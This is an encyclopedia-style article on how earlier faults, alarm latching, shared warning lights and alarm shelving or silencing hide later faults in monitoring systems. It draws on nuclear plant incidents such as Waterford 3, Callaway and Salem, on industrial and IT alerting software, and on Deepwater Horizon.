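# Masked second failures in monitoring instruments already marked out of service

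## What a masked second failure is

A masked second failure is a fault that nobody notices because an earlier fault, or people's response to it, has removed the sign that would have revealed it. The problem mainly affects sensors, alarms and other monitoring instruments that someone has already marked as broken. A warning lamp that is already lit cannot light up again, and an operator who has learned to disregard a gauge will probably disregard it even when it is right. Aviation, nuclear power, process plants and computing have the longest record of such cases, and the problem also applies to the monitors that developers place around AI systems.

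A case from 2022 shows how hard it can be to tell which fault came first. Waterford 3, a nuclear power station run by Entergy in Louisiana, has two monitors, A and B, that measure radiation inside the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) after an accident. On 13 April 2022, with the reactor shut down for refuelling, engineers found that the procedure for calibrating monitor A was wrong, and the plant declared the monitor inoperable. Five days later, they traced the start of fluctuations in its signal to a circuit board that technicians had fitted in July 2012. They now suspected both the board and the connector that carried the detector's signal to it. Entergy acknowledged in its report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Operation Prohibited by Technical Specifications Due to Radiation Monitor Calibration Error* (2022), that monitor A had been outside its required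 accuracy for about ten years.

| Fault in monitor A | When it began | When engineers found it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of circuit board | 10 July 2012 | April 2022 | 1 September 2013 |
| Calibration by a faulty procedure | September 2013 | 13 April 2022 | May 2022 |
| Damaged signal connector | No date given | After 18 April 2022 | 2 May 2022 |

The wrong board and the bad calibration both predate the flag by more than eight years. Entergy attributed the connector fault to continuous manipulation of the cable but gave no starting date, so nobody can tell whether it came before or after the calibration error. It very likely predates the flag as well. The dates therefore do not support the idea that the flag hid two further faults. The flag helped, because the troubleshooting that followed it uncovered the other faults.

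They went unnoticed for a decade for more ordinary reasons. The signal had fluctuated since 2012, and technicians had replaced other parts without curing it. In September 2013 they fitted the correct model of board without realising that the old one had been the wrong model, so the table lists a fault that ended before anyone found it. Entergy also blamed inadequate trending after maintenance, meaning that engineers did not reliably compare a repaired monitor's output with its earlier output. If masking happened at Waterford, it probably happened during this period, before there was any flag. The display already fluctuated for unknown reasons, so fluctuation from a worn connector would have looked like part of the same problem.

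### The basic terms

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical engineering. Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state" (*fault*, 2015). The deficiency may come from design, manufacture or maintenance, so a detector in good condition but badly calibrated has a fault. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), instead defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". Under this definition, human errors may cause failures but do not count as failures. Monitor B at Waterford turned out to have been wrong since about the time the plant was built. The IEC's definition covers such an instrument, but the FAA's does not quite fit it.

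A flag is a status, set by a person or by software, that records an instrument as failed, degraded or out of service. For example, Monitor B began to give sporadic readings on 13 June 2022, about a month after it returned from repair. According to Entergy's *Radiation Monitor Inoperable Greater Than 7 Days* (2022), operations staff declared it inoperable at 5:30 that afternoon and opened an entry in the plant's Equipment Out of Service log, while the chemistry department set up the alternative monitoring that the plant's rules required. "Out of service" is narrower than "flagged" and means that people have deliberately taken the instrument out of use, usually to repair it. A flagged instrument may still be running, and people may still be looking at it.

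The first fault is the known one behind the out-of-service flag. A second fault is any fault that arises while the first is still open, and one becomes more likely the longer the first stays open. Waterford's monitor A is an imperfect example under this strict definition, because engineers did not discover its faults in the order they arose.

Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024) defines a latent fault as a "fault that has not become apparent". Preventive maintenance or a system failure may eventually reveal it. Monitor B had a latent fault from the plant's construction, when a vendor miscalculated the conversion factor, the number that turns the detector's current into a radiation dose rate. Entergy's *Operation Prohibited by Technical Specifications Due to Inadequate Radiation Monitor Calibration Procedures* (2022) dates the resulting wrong readings to at least December 1984, more than 37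 years before engineers caught the mistake.

Electropedia's *fault masking* (2015) defines masking as a "condition in which one fault prevents the detection of another", and the IEC adds that it may conceal a progressive loss of redundancy. For flagged instruments the definition needs widening a little, because the second fault is often hidden by people's response to the first, such as muting the alarm or telling the next shift to ignore the gauge. A workable test is whether anyone would have noticed the second fault if the first had not occurred. By this test, the fault in Monitor B's conversion factor was latent but not masked, because no earlier fault hid it. It went unnoticed for decades because nobody carried out a check that would have exposed it.

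Readers from software may know the term in nearly the opposite sense. In that field, engineers value fault masking as a technique for keeping faults from introducing errors into a system's output, a definition Electropedia also records. The two senses are related, since a system that tolerates its first fault may give its operators little reason to look for it. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) examines a 2005 Boeing 777 upset in which flight systems used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty.

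### Four places where a second fault can lie

The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single element can fail during a flight, and then to consider later failures in the same flight, "whether detected or latent". In a flagged instrument, there are four places to look for a second fault.

A masked second failure can be in another part of the same instrument, as it was with Monitor A's connector. The damaged connector made the monitor read lower than the true radiation level, while the bad calibration made its output inconsistent and nonlinear. The operator saw both faults as a single wrong reading on one display, and no one could have told from that reading alone that there were two. Engineers replaced the connector and the board on the same day, and Entergy did not estimate how much of the error each had caused.

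At Waterford, monitor A first drew attention because its reading differed significantly from monitor B's, when the two should have been nearly the same. Such a comparison can show that at least one instrument is wrong but not that the other is right, even though B is the obvious one to rely on when A is out. In this case both were wrong. Eleven days after the plant declared A inoperable, engineers found that B had the wrong conversion factor and declared it inoperable too. NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2023), an inspection report, gives B's reading as 29.8 percent too low, against a normal tolerance of 15 percent either way.

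**The flagging or alarm system.** At 1:00 a.m. on 17 October 1992, every annunciator in the main control room of the Callaway nuclear plant was inoperable. An annunciator is a panel of labelled alarm windows that light up when something goes wrong, so a dead one looks much like one in a plant with no problems. The operators did not know about the loss, and the NRC recorded that engineers discovered it two days later while reviewing operating data. That December, the Salem 2 plant lost all its overhead annunciators for about an hour and a half, again without the operators' knowledge. The NRC's investigators thought the most likely cause was that a member of the shift had typed the wrong keystrokes at a computer.

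The second failure can be in the monitored process itself, where it is the fault the instrument exists to detect. Waterford's two monitors feed an emergency action level, a threshold at which staff must declare an emergency. The NRC found that with both monitors wrong, this threshold was ineffective for a General Emergency in one kind of event. It judged that staff would still have reached an appropriate declaration, though "in a degraded manner", and Entergy rated the risk as low because other thresholds overlapped with this one. No accident tested these judgments. The process is still the location that matters most, because a fault in the connector, the backup or the alarm panel does its harm when something also goes wrong in the process and nobody finds out in time.

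### Masking, common cause and cascade

People confuse masking with common-cause failure and cascading failure. Those two terms describe why a second fault happened, while masking describes why nobody noticed it.

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several items that engineers would otherwise have treated as independent. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) warns that the possibility of such failures reduces the effectiveness of redundancy. This happened at Waterford, where the monitors' shared calibration procedure failed to allow for the small radioactive "keep-alive" source inside each one. The source gives the detector something to register when radiation in the containment is too low to measure. Entergy formally reported the omission as a single cause that had contributed to the loss of two independent channels. The FAA would count such a pair as a single failure,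 because its definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent.

A common cause can also mask the error it produces. If one mistake shifts two instruments' readings by the same amount in the same direction, the readings still agree, and comparing them does not reveal the mistake. Monitors A and B probably disagreed because each also had faults that the other did not. If the keep-alive source had been the only problem, the engineers might have seen two matching readings and investigated no further.

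In a cascade, the first fault causes the second. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the definition from the safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, in which the failure of one element causes other elements of the same item to fail. Electropedia's *secondary failure* (2015) gives the IEC's term for a failure caused by another item's fault. The term is easily confused with "second fault", which means only a fault that comes later, whether or not the first caused it. Monitor A's connector is a borderline case. Technicians probably wore it out while looking for the source of the fluctuations, though Entergy did not make that link. If so, the first fault led to the damage indirectly, through the repair.

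The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Separate calibration procedures would have protected Waterford's two channels from a shared mistake. Isolation between components, one of the FAA's principles of fail-safe design, stops one failure from causing another. Neither measure prevents masking, which requires only two unrelated faults and one missing signal. The FAA principles relevant to masking are failure annunciation and checkability, the capability to check a component's condition.

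### Why "unavailable" is a poor description

Plants, airlines and data centres tend to record a flagged instrument's condition in a single word, such as "unavailable", "failed" or "inoperable". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance to its inspectors defines operability as the capability of a system or component to perform its specified safety function. "Inoperable" therefore means that the instrument cannot be relied on for that function. This is a sound basis for a legal duty to act, but it gives almost no other information about the instrument's condition.

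A fault can be partial. The definition in *fault*, from the OPC Foundation, an industrial automation standards body, includes a "reduction in, or loss of" the capability to perform a function. Waterford used the word "inoperable" for three different conditions within about two months. In April, monitor A gave no reliable indication, and monitor B read low. Engineers later calculated how low, and someone who had known the figure at the time might have corrected for it or at least watched the trend. In June, monitor B worked intermittently. An operator who saw only "B inoperable" in both months could not have told which functions still worked.

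Entergy and the NRC describe the size of the April error differently, and the label "inoperable" fits both accounts. Entergy wrote that monitor B had missed a requirement to be accurate within a factor of two. The NRC reported that the monitor read 29.8 percent low, which is well within a factor of two. The error may have been larger elsewhere in the monitor's range, or the company and the regulator may have been measuring different things.

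The word also stays the same when the instrument's condition changes. When staff flagged monitor B in June, it was giving sporadic indication because a circuit board had failed. Entergy planned to send the board back to the vendor, expected the repair to take until late August, and expected a new replacement by 21 December. With the board out, the monitor would presumably give no signal at all. If the detector or its cable then failed as well, no reading would show the failure, and the log entry would still be correct. To help staff detect a second fault, the entry would have to list the functions lost, the functions still working, and the date someone last checked.

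## How one warning light or status bit hides a later fault

A warning light can stay on while an instrument gets worse, just as the word "inoperable" can stay correct in a log. Information about a fault passes through several steps of electronics or software before it reaches the person who should see it. Most of these steps discard detail, which can hide a later fault.

In a typical control room, when something in the plant goes outside its limits, an electrical contact opens or closes, or a program compares a reading with a limit. The result is a single bit that means normal or bad. Logic combines this bit with others, because there is rarely room for a separate alarm window for every fault. The NRC's *Callaway Loss of Annunciators Event* (1992) reports 1,400 alarm points and 683 windows at that plant, or about two points per window. A memory circuit may hold the combined result. Another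 circuit detects the change from normal to bad, sounds a horn and makes the window flash. When an operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, the horn stops and the light becomes steady.

### What a shared light can show

Suppose one light covers two faults and comes on when either of them is present.

| Fault A | Fault B | Light (A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Off |
| Absent | Present | On |
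| Present | Absent | On |
| Present | Present | On |

Suppose faults A and B share a warning light that is on whenever at least one of them is present. If A is absent, the arrival of B turns the light on. If A is already present, the light is already on, and the arrival of B doesn't change it. A brighter lamp or a more attentive operator would not help, because the logic driving the light gives the same output for A alone as for A and B together. The problem grows with the number of inputs. Ten faults can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and a light that they share is on in 1,023 of them.

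The light gives a clue to fault B only after technicians repair fault A, when it stays on because B is still there. The masking ends if someone asks why, but it is easy to assume that the repair did not work.

### Alerts that respond only to a change

The horn usually sounds only at the moment when a condition turns bad. If S is the status of the shared warning, with 1 for bad and 0 for normal, the rule is:

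alert now = (S is 1 now) and (S was 0 a moment ago)

When fault A arrives, the shared status bit S changes from 0 to 1 and the horn sounds. When fault B arrives, S is already 1, so it doesn't change and the horn stays quiet. The alert is working as designed, and nobody has muted it, as an operator does by shelving an alarm or a software engineer does by setting a silence.

A horn that sounded for as long as anything was wrong would make a control room unworkable. Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island concluded that continual horns and flashing annunciator windows distracted the operators and made the accident harder to diagnose, as Rankin, Duvernoy and colleagues report in *Near-Term Improvements for Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Annunciator Systems* (1983).

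### Latched faults and reflash

Some faults last only a moment, and a warning light that went out with them would leave no trace. Designers therefore often latch the warning, so that it stays on until someone resets it. Rankin and colleagues explain that operators then always know which alarm point tripped, which helps them track down alarms that come on for no apparent reason. Nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants typically latch their alarms. The aerospace industry chose cockpit alerts that cancel themselves, so that pilots can see at once whether their action has worked. Maintenance messages on aircraft such as the Boeing 777 can still latch, however.

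A latched bit shows that a fault has occurred at least once since the last reset. It looks the same whether the fault has occurred once or fifty times, and it does not change if an intermittent fault becomes permanent. A reset makes the warning usable again but can cause other problems. At the Maine Yankee nuclear plant in March 1993, a technician tried to clear flashing trouble indications by rebooting a control processor. The next day an engineer found that the diverse scram system, a backup means of shutting down the reactor, had been inoperable since the reboot. The NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) attributes this partly to insufficient training.

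Reflash is the standard remedy for a shared window. It gives each input its own change detector, placed before the logic that combines the inputs, so that a new alarm restarts the flashing and the horn even if the window is already lit. Rankin and colleagues call it necessary wherever one window covers several alarm points. They use the term "re-alarm" when a single alarm point goes past its limit again.

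Reflash alerts operators to a second fault, but once an operator acknowledges the new alarm, the window returns to the same steady light it showed with one fault. Operators on the next shift will see one lit window and, unless somebody tells them otherwise, will probably assume there is one problem. Reflash also does nothing when both faults act through the same contact, since a closed contact cannot close again.

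Operators can add some of the missing detail by hand. Rankin and colleagues suggest attaching a letter M to a window that is lit because of maintenance. The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey uses red tape under its *Operator Burdens Program* (procedure OP-AA-102-103-1001). A single diagonal strip across a window with several inputs means that one or more of them are inoperable or unreliable, but reflash still works, so the remaining inputs can raise an alarm. Two strips in an X mean that the whole window is inoperable. Salem's *2020 NRC Written Exam* for reactor operators, which an unofficial study site reproduces, covers these markings in a question on *Operator Burdens / Annunciator Marking*.

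One of the wrong answers candidates are offered is that a single strip means no new alarms will come through. An operator who believed this would ignore a window that still worked. But the tape can also hide a second failure. A single strip means "one or more", the same "or" as in the truth table, so the correct marking is still one strip after a second input fails.

### A documented rule in iFIX

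GE Vernova's iFIX, control-room software for industrial plants, can mask a later alarm under a rule the company publishes. In iFIX, a "block" typically handles one measured value, such as the level in a tank. If a block already in alarm generates a more severe alarm, iFIX updates both the alarm status and the alarm value on the operator's summary screen. If the new alarm is of equal or lower severity, iFIX updates the value but leaves the status unchanged as long as the block's earlier alarms are unacknowledged. The plant's database configuration determines whether operators get repeat alarms from a block at all.

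iFIX ranks High and Low alarms as equally severe. Suppose a tank overfills, nobody acknowledges the High alarm, and the tank then drains below its lower limit. The status remains High until an operator acknowledges it, even though the value beside it may already be low. An operator who reads only the status will miss this contradiction and may try to drain a nearly empty tank.

The rule is presumably meant to keep the most serious unacknowledged alarm in view when the screen has one line for each block. Screen designers can instead link a display to the current alarm, which changes with every new alarm state, but an unacknowledged alarm can then disappear from that display.

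### Codes, counts, severity and time stamps

An invented example makes the alternatives easier to compare. A system develops two medium-severity faults, A and C, and one low-severity fault, B. The software that updates the display later stops, and then fault D occurs.

| Time | Event | Shared light | Highest severity | Fault count | Fault codes | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A begins | On | Medium | 1 | A | 10:00 |
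| 11:00 | B begins | On | Medium | 2 | A, B | 11:00 |
| 12:00 | A ends, C begins | On | Medium | 2 | B, C | 12:00 |
| 13:00 | Display stops updating | On | Medium | 2 | B, C | 12:00 |
| 14:00 | D begins | On | Medium | 2 | B, C | 12:00 |

Severity upgrades need no extra space, since the window only changes colour or label when a worse fault occurs. But designers must rank the faults in advance, and the ranking can be wrong when faults combine. A minor fault in a backup matters a great deal once the main instrument has failed, but it doesn't raise the highest severity, so the window doesn't change.

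A fault count rises when B appears but does not change when C replaces A at noon. The count also depends on what the software treats as one fault. On 16 October 1992, the failure of a single power supply at Callaway disabled 193 windows. A count of failed windows would have risen by 193, and one more would have been hard to notice.

Separate codes preserve the most information, but they take up more space and more of the operator's attention. Rankin and colleagues describe a window labelled as pump trouble, which might mean low oil pressure or no suction. They thought a separate window for each cause would leave operators with too many windows, and suggested keeping the general window and showing the specific cause on a computer screen. This seems the best arrangement for finding a second fault, if operators look at the screen after the window has gone steady.

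The time of last change takes up little room and registers every event in the table until 1 p.m. But an operator has to remember the previous time to notice a change, and an input that flickers on and off will keep resetting the time. An old time may mean either that nothing has happened since noon or that the display has stopped. From 1 p.m. onwards, every column is frozen, including the codes.

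### Salem Unit 2, December 1992

This happened at Salem Unit 2 on 13 December 1992, with the reactor at full power. The plant had installed a new computerised system for its overhead annunciators earlier that year. At 7:45 p.m. the annunciator windows stopped updating.

At 9:26 p.m. an operator noticed an alarm printing on the auxiliary alarm typewriter, which keeps a paper record in the control room, and saw that the matching overhead window was dark. The crew then found from the clock on the annunciator's processor that the annunciator had not been working since 7:45. The NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Dispatched to Salem Unit 2* (1992) therefore put the loss at an hour and 41 minutes, which later accounts round to 90 minutes. A manual reset fixed the problem in less than three minutes.

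The NRC later described how a few keystrokes could suspend the computer's link to the alarm windows. Someone at a remote workstation was trying to retrieve status data, but a switch was in the wrong position and sent the commands to a high-priority link. The characters happened to form a valid command that needed more data, and while the computer waited for that data, it suspended its other links, including the one to the windows. The NRC's inspection team could not establish who had typed the characters or whether it was an accident. It criticised the design for putting other tasks ahead of displaying alarms and for not indicating when the system had failed. It also found that nobody had trained the operators to check routinely that the system was working.

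At Salem, the alarm display failed. Nobody had marked anything as out of service, so this was not a masked second failure in the strict sense. But the frozen panel did fail to show a later change in the plant. The system detected the change and printed an alarm on the typewriter, while the window that should have lit stayed dark.

The plant's emergency rules required an Alert, the second-lowest class of emergency, if the annunciators were out for a sustained 15 minutes. Salem had trained its operators to count from the time of discovery, so a loss of 101 minutes counted as less than three minutes, and the company declared no emergency. Under that reading, an unnoticed loss can last indefinitely without requiring an Alert.

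### Heartbeats and missing data

A heartbeat is a signal that a system sends at fixed intervals while running. If the signal doesn't arrive within a set time, a separate device raises an alarm. Salem's processor clock gave similar information, but the operators looked at it only after the typewriter alerted them. With a heartbeat and a one-minute limit, the windows would probably have been out for a few minutes instead of 101.

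The heartbeat has to travel by the same route as the alarms. At Salem, a heartbeat on the high-priority link might have continued while the link to the windows was suspended. The missed-heartbeat alarm also needs its own display, since a frozen panel cannot show it. A short time limit causes false alarms whenever a message is late, while a long one extends the period without a working display. Even a perfect heartbeat shows only that messages are arriving, so Waterford's monitor B could have sent one throughout the 37 years its readings were wrong.

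Designers must also decide what a display shows when its input disappears. It can hold the last state, as Salem's did, or change to normal or to alarm. At Callaway, a window that lost its input power either lit up or stayed dark, depending on the type of contact and logic behind it.

On the night of 17 October 1992, the crew already knew that the annunciator system was faulty, and technicians were finishing the replacement of one of the four field power supplies that feed its alarm contacts. At 1:00 a.m. a short circuit blew the fuses on all four supplies. This disabled all 683 windows, but about 360 of them lit up. The NRC found that the crew took the dark windows as a sign that half the system still worked. An operator on the previous shift had known that dark windows could be dead too, but had not passed this on.

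The technicians restored power at 1:56 a.m. and the lit windows cleared. The crew pressed the lamp-test buttons, saw the windows light up and assumed that the system was working, although a lamp test checks very little besides the lamps. 163 windows were still inoperable, probably because an electrical surge had blown fuses in a different set of power supplies, and the operators knew of problems with only five. The system was not fully working again until 7:37 that evening. This is close to a pure case of masking, since the crew attributed what they saw to a fault they already knew about and underestimated the new one.

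A rule that treats missing data as a fault would have lit all 683 windows and made the total loss obvious, but such a rule also produces false alarms. Callaway's plant computer produced many that night, including one for a safety injection pump, and the operators lost confidence in the computer. The rule can also mask later faults. In GE Vernova's ranking, a communication error, which iFIX shows as a "BAD" value, is more severe than any process alarm, so it replaces the block's previous status. If the signal then returns with the tank dangerously full, the status stays at communication error until someone acknowledges it. A separate field for "no data" would prevent this but add one more item to the screen.

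Salem 2 lost its overhead annunciators again on 3 February 1999, while technicians were servicing one of the two processors that run them. As they reloaded its settings, they accidentally disrupted the other processor, the only one still working. Staff recognised the loss at about the time it happened, and it probably helped that people were already working on the system. According to the NRC's *Loss of Overhead Annunciators at Salem Unit 2* (1999), the plant brought in extra operators to watch other indicators and kept them there until both processors were working.

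### How much risk a lost display adds

Ibarra (1993), in *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*, counted 110 substantial losses of annunciators or computers at American reactors between January 1985 and March 1993, or about one every seven reactor-years. The annunciator losses of known length lasted about two hours on average. He estimated that they added little risk at full power. An average reactor shut down automatically about twice a year, but only four automatic shutdowns in 800 reactor-years, or 0.005 per reactor each year, had coincided with a loss of annunciators. If operators without annunciators were twice as likely to make an error that damaged the core, the total risk of core damage from automatic shutdowns would rise by 0.25 percent (0.005 ÷ 2).

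The estimate is reassuring about the loss of a whole panel during normal operation, but it doesn't cover the loss of individual windows, which plants rarely reported. It also excludes periods when the reactor was at low power or shut down, when many automatic protections are off. More than half of the annunciator losses happened in those periods. Ibarra thought that operators would probably notice a dead panel as soon as something else went wrong, but he made an exception for individual annunciators. He examined 319 reports of reactor shutdowns and found none that he could blame on an inoperable window. That is some evidence, but it covers only faults that ended in a shutdown, and a masked fault may have no effect for years.

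The NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), a review of research on alarm design, found support for telling operators how reliable an alarm is, which Salem's red tape does crudely. But it found too little research to support guidance on designing alarms that help operators detect a secondary event.

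## How suppressed and silenced alarms hide a later fault

An alarm window can also be dark because someone has suppressed the alarm. Operators and engineers do this routinely, often because they already know about the fault causing it. The alarm then stays off the screen even if a new fault triggers it.

IEC 62682, the international standard for managing alarms in process plants, defines suppression as any mechanism that keeps an alarm from the operator while the condition behind it is present (OPC Foundation, *E.2 Terms*). A suppressed alarm can therefore indicate a real condition in the plant.

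### Why people suppress alarms

When a nuclear reactor trips, or shuts down suddenly, hundreds of alarms can go off within minutes. EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a study for the American power industry's research institute, found that operators typically have to ignore these alarms at first, so the alarms mostly distract them. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and IEC 62682 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Many of the alarms are redundant. If a pump stops, the flow and pressure downstream will fall, and each may have its own alarm.

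Equipment under repair causes standing alarms. A level sensor on a workbench may read zero for a week, which keeps the low-level alarm for its tank on. If this alarm shares a window with others, suppressing it can make a later fault easier to see, because the window goes dark and the next fault can light it again. This works only if the technician suppresses just the broken input, not the whole window.

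EPRI found that operators consistently prefer the schemes that remove the most alarms during an upset, as long as no information disappears completely. This preference doesn't show that they catch more faults with those schemes. EPRI also describes a display that picks out the unusual alarms after a trip and leaves the full list intact.

### Shelved, suppressed by design and out of service

The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. In *ISA-18.2 technical reports for special applications*, Fitzpatrick, Metzger and colleagues trace the 2014 standard IEC 62682 back to it. IEC 62682 lists three kinds of suppression: shelving, suppression by design and out of service. OPC UA, a specification for exchanging data between industrial devices and software, has a state for each. The OPC Foundation's *5.8 Alarm model* notes that different people or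 systems generally use each one.

| State | Who sets it | What the software still tracks | What the operator stops seeing | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved | Operator | Every change between normal and alarm | The alarm | A timer runs out, the alarm returns to normal, or the operator unshelves it |
| Suppressed by design | The control software | Every change between normal and alarm | The alarm | The plant condition that triggered the suppression ends |
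| Out of service | Maintenance staff | Every change between normal and alarm | The alarm | Someone puts the alarm back in service |

The middle columns are the same in every row because the alarm keeps working in all three states, and the operator's screen typically doesn't show it. By contrast, the software doesn't process a disabled alarm at all, as the OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms* explains. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 have dropped disabling, and IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026) keeps it only for compatibility with older systems and recommends against it. During an overflow, the operator on duty would see the same blank space whether the high-level alarm was shelved or disabled. Afterward, engineers can look up when a shelved alarm became active, if the plant logged its alarms, but a disabled alarm leaves no such record.

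The OPC Foundation's *5.8.17 ShelvedStateMachineType* specifies two kinds of shelving, including timed shelving, in which an operator hides an alarm for a fixed period. This suits an alarm that goes off more than ten times a minute, which an operator might shelve for a few minutes. The alarm stays hidden for the whole period, however often it goes off. If a loose wire caused the first ten alarms and an overfilled tank causes the eleventh, the operator won't see the eleventh until the period ends.

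One-shot shelving hides an alarm until it returns to normal. A typical use is for a reading that hovers on the boundary between High and the more serious HighHigh. The alarm is active on both sides of that boundary, so it stays shelved. But if an operator shelves a tank's level alarm at High, the tank can keep filling past HighHigh and nothing new will appear on the screen. Applying one-shot shelving to an inactive alarm hides its next activation from start to finish. A maximum shelving time would limit this, but the setting is optional. Without it, the countdown starts at the longest duration the software can store.

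In suppression by design, software hides alarms automatically, without an operator's decision. For example, engineers might set it to suppress a tank's low-level alarm whenever the tank is not in use. OPC UA lets them link alarms to a set of signals called a suppression group. If any signal in the group is true, the software suppresses every linked alarm. Suppose a "pump stopped" signal suppresses the pump's alarms for low flow, low pressure and a hot bearing. If that signal sticks at true, the pump can run with all three alarms hidden, and no timer will restore them. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that such advanced methods add complexity. They advise plants to use them only where truly needed and to include them in testing and audits.

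The out-of-service state suits an instrument that technicians have removed for repair. But OPC UA's maximum time applies only to shelving, so an alarm can stay out of service until someone remembers to restore it.

An alarm can be in more than one of these states at once. OPC UA combines them in a single property, SuppressedOrShelved, which is true when at least one state applies. Like a shared warning light, the property doesn't show which states apply or how many. Suppose an operator shelves a chattering alarm for an hour, and a technician then takes its sensor out of service. After the hour, the property is still true and the alarm remains hidden. An operator who expected the alarm to return may conclude that the problem has gone away.

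If the alarm software restarts, it should restore all these states. If it cannot determine whether an alarm was suppressed, the specification requires it to treat the alarm as unsuppressed. This may bring back a burst of old nuisance alarms, but that is safer than hiding a new alarm.

Products don't always follow the same pattern. In WinCC OA, a control-room program, suppression by design prevents the software from generating alerts, according to WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*. This is closer to disabling than to the OPC UA state of the same name. WinCC OA's out-of-service mode still displays alerts, but in a different style, and leaves them out of the plant's alarm statistics. An operator moving from one plant to another could easily misjudge what "out of service" hides.

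### Silences, inhibition and downtime in computing

Prometheus is an open-source program that checks computer systems against alerting rules. It passes its alerts to a companion program, Alertmanager, which groups them and sends notifications by email or to a paging service. Prometheus' *alertmanager.md* describes two ways to withhold notifications. A silence withholds them for a set time for every alert whose labels match a pattern. An inhibition rule withholds them for some alerts while a related alert is active. The term "silence" can mislead readers from industrial plants, because silencing an alarm in OPC UA stops only the sound.

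Nagios and Icinga, which monitor servers and networks, offer scheduled downtime and acknowledgements. Scheduled downtime stops notifications about a host or service during planned work. Acknowledging a problem shows colleagues that someone is dealing with it and stops further reminders.

| Mechanism | Who sets it | What continues | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Engineer, for a known problem or planned work | Rule checks and alert status | Notifications for all matching alerts | At the set time, or earlier if someone ends it |
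| Inhibition rule | Engineer, in the configuration | Rule checks and alert status | Notifications for the dependent alerts | When the alert that triggered it clears |
| Scheduled downtime | Engineer, usually in advance | Checks and status display | Notifications about the chosen host or service | At the end of the window, or if someone cancels it |
| Sticky acknowledgement | Whoever takes on the problem | Checks and status display | Further notifications about the problem | When the check returns to normal, or if someone removes it |

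Silences exist for much the same reason as shelving. O'Reilly's *Chapter 19. Alertmanager* says there is no sense in paging the on-call engineer about a problem the team already knows about. Grafana's *Configure silences*, documentation for an older version of another monitoring program, explains that the rules still run during a silence and the alerts still appear in the interface. At night, though, probably nobody is looking at the interface, and the silence stops the page that was supposed to wake someone.

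An inhibition rule can hide a real failure if a broken check triggers it. Grafana's *Inhibition rules* describes a rule that responds to an alert that a computer is down by withholding the alerts for all the services that were running on it. Suppose the computer is fine but the check that tests it has broken. The false alert stays active, and if one of the services starts to fail, nobody gets a notification. Grafana warns that a careless rule can "silently suppress alerts" and suggests silences or scheduled mute periods for most purposes. It also has no dedicated screen for managing inhibition rules, so a team may have trouble finding out which ones are in force.

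Sticky acknowledgements can hide a change in a check's result. Checks in Nagios and Icinga return one of four results for a service: OK, warning, critical or unknown. An ordinary acknowledgement lapses when the result changes, but a sticky one lasts until the result is OK. Suppose the script that measures free disk space breaks and returns "unknown", and an engineer gives it a sticky acknowledgement. The disk then fills up, and a week later the script starts working again. The result changes from "unknown" to "critical" without passing through OK, so the acknowledgement remains and nobody is notified about the full disk. With an ordinary acknowledgement, the change would have triggered a notification.

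### A silence that is too wide

In this invented example, a faulty disk temperature sensor on a database server called db7 keeps reporting 90 °C, and Alertmanager keeps paging the on-call engineer. At 5 p.m. on Friday, she silences every alert with the label host = db7 for 72 hours. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, the server's network card starts to lose data. Prometheus detects this and sends an alert, but Alertmanager silences it because it has the same host label. If nobody looks at the screen, the fault stays hidden for 63 hours, until the silence ends at 5 p.m. on Monday.

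The engineer could have added the alert's name to the pattern, or both the name and the disk. Alertmanager silences only alerts that match every part of the pattern.

| Event on db7 | Silence on host | Silence on host and alert name | Silence on host, alert name and disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk 1 sensor gives false reading | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Disk 1 really overheats | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
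| Disk 2 overheats | Hidden | Hidden | Notification |
| Disk 1 fills up | Hidden | Notification | Notification |
| Network card loses data | Hidden | Notification | Notification |

If a colleague replaces the wide silence with the narrowest one on Saturday morning, the network alert will still be active, and Alertmanager will send the notification within minutes under its usual settings. If the network card had recovered an hour earlier, Alertmanager would send no notification, and the team would learn of the fault only by reading the history.

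Narrowing the silence can't help with the second row. If disk 1 really overheats, its alert has the same labels as the false one, so no pattern can separate them. The team would need another measurement, such as the temperature of the air leaving the server.

An engineer can't limit a silence to disk 1 if the temperature alert has no label identifying the disk. Patterns can also match more than people intend. One that covers every name beginning with "db7" would silence db70 through db79 as well as db7.

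### Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig off the coast of Louisiana, killing eleven people. The rig's owner, Transocean, later disputed claims that its crew had bypassed the alarms.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that some gas detectors were "bypassed or inoperable" at the time of the explosions, but that several gas alarms did reach the bridge. The detection system could not shut down the engines automatically. The bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so by hand, and nobody shut them down. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. The crew also failed to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors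 had gone off.

The claim that the crew routinely inhibited detectors rests on testimony. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that it was standard practice to set some of them so that gas would show on the control panel without sounding an alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he said he had discovered about a year earlier that the general alarm was inhibited, and was told that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

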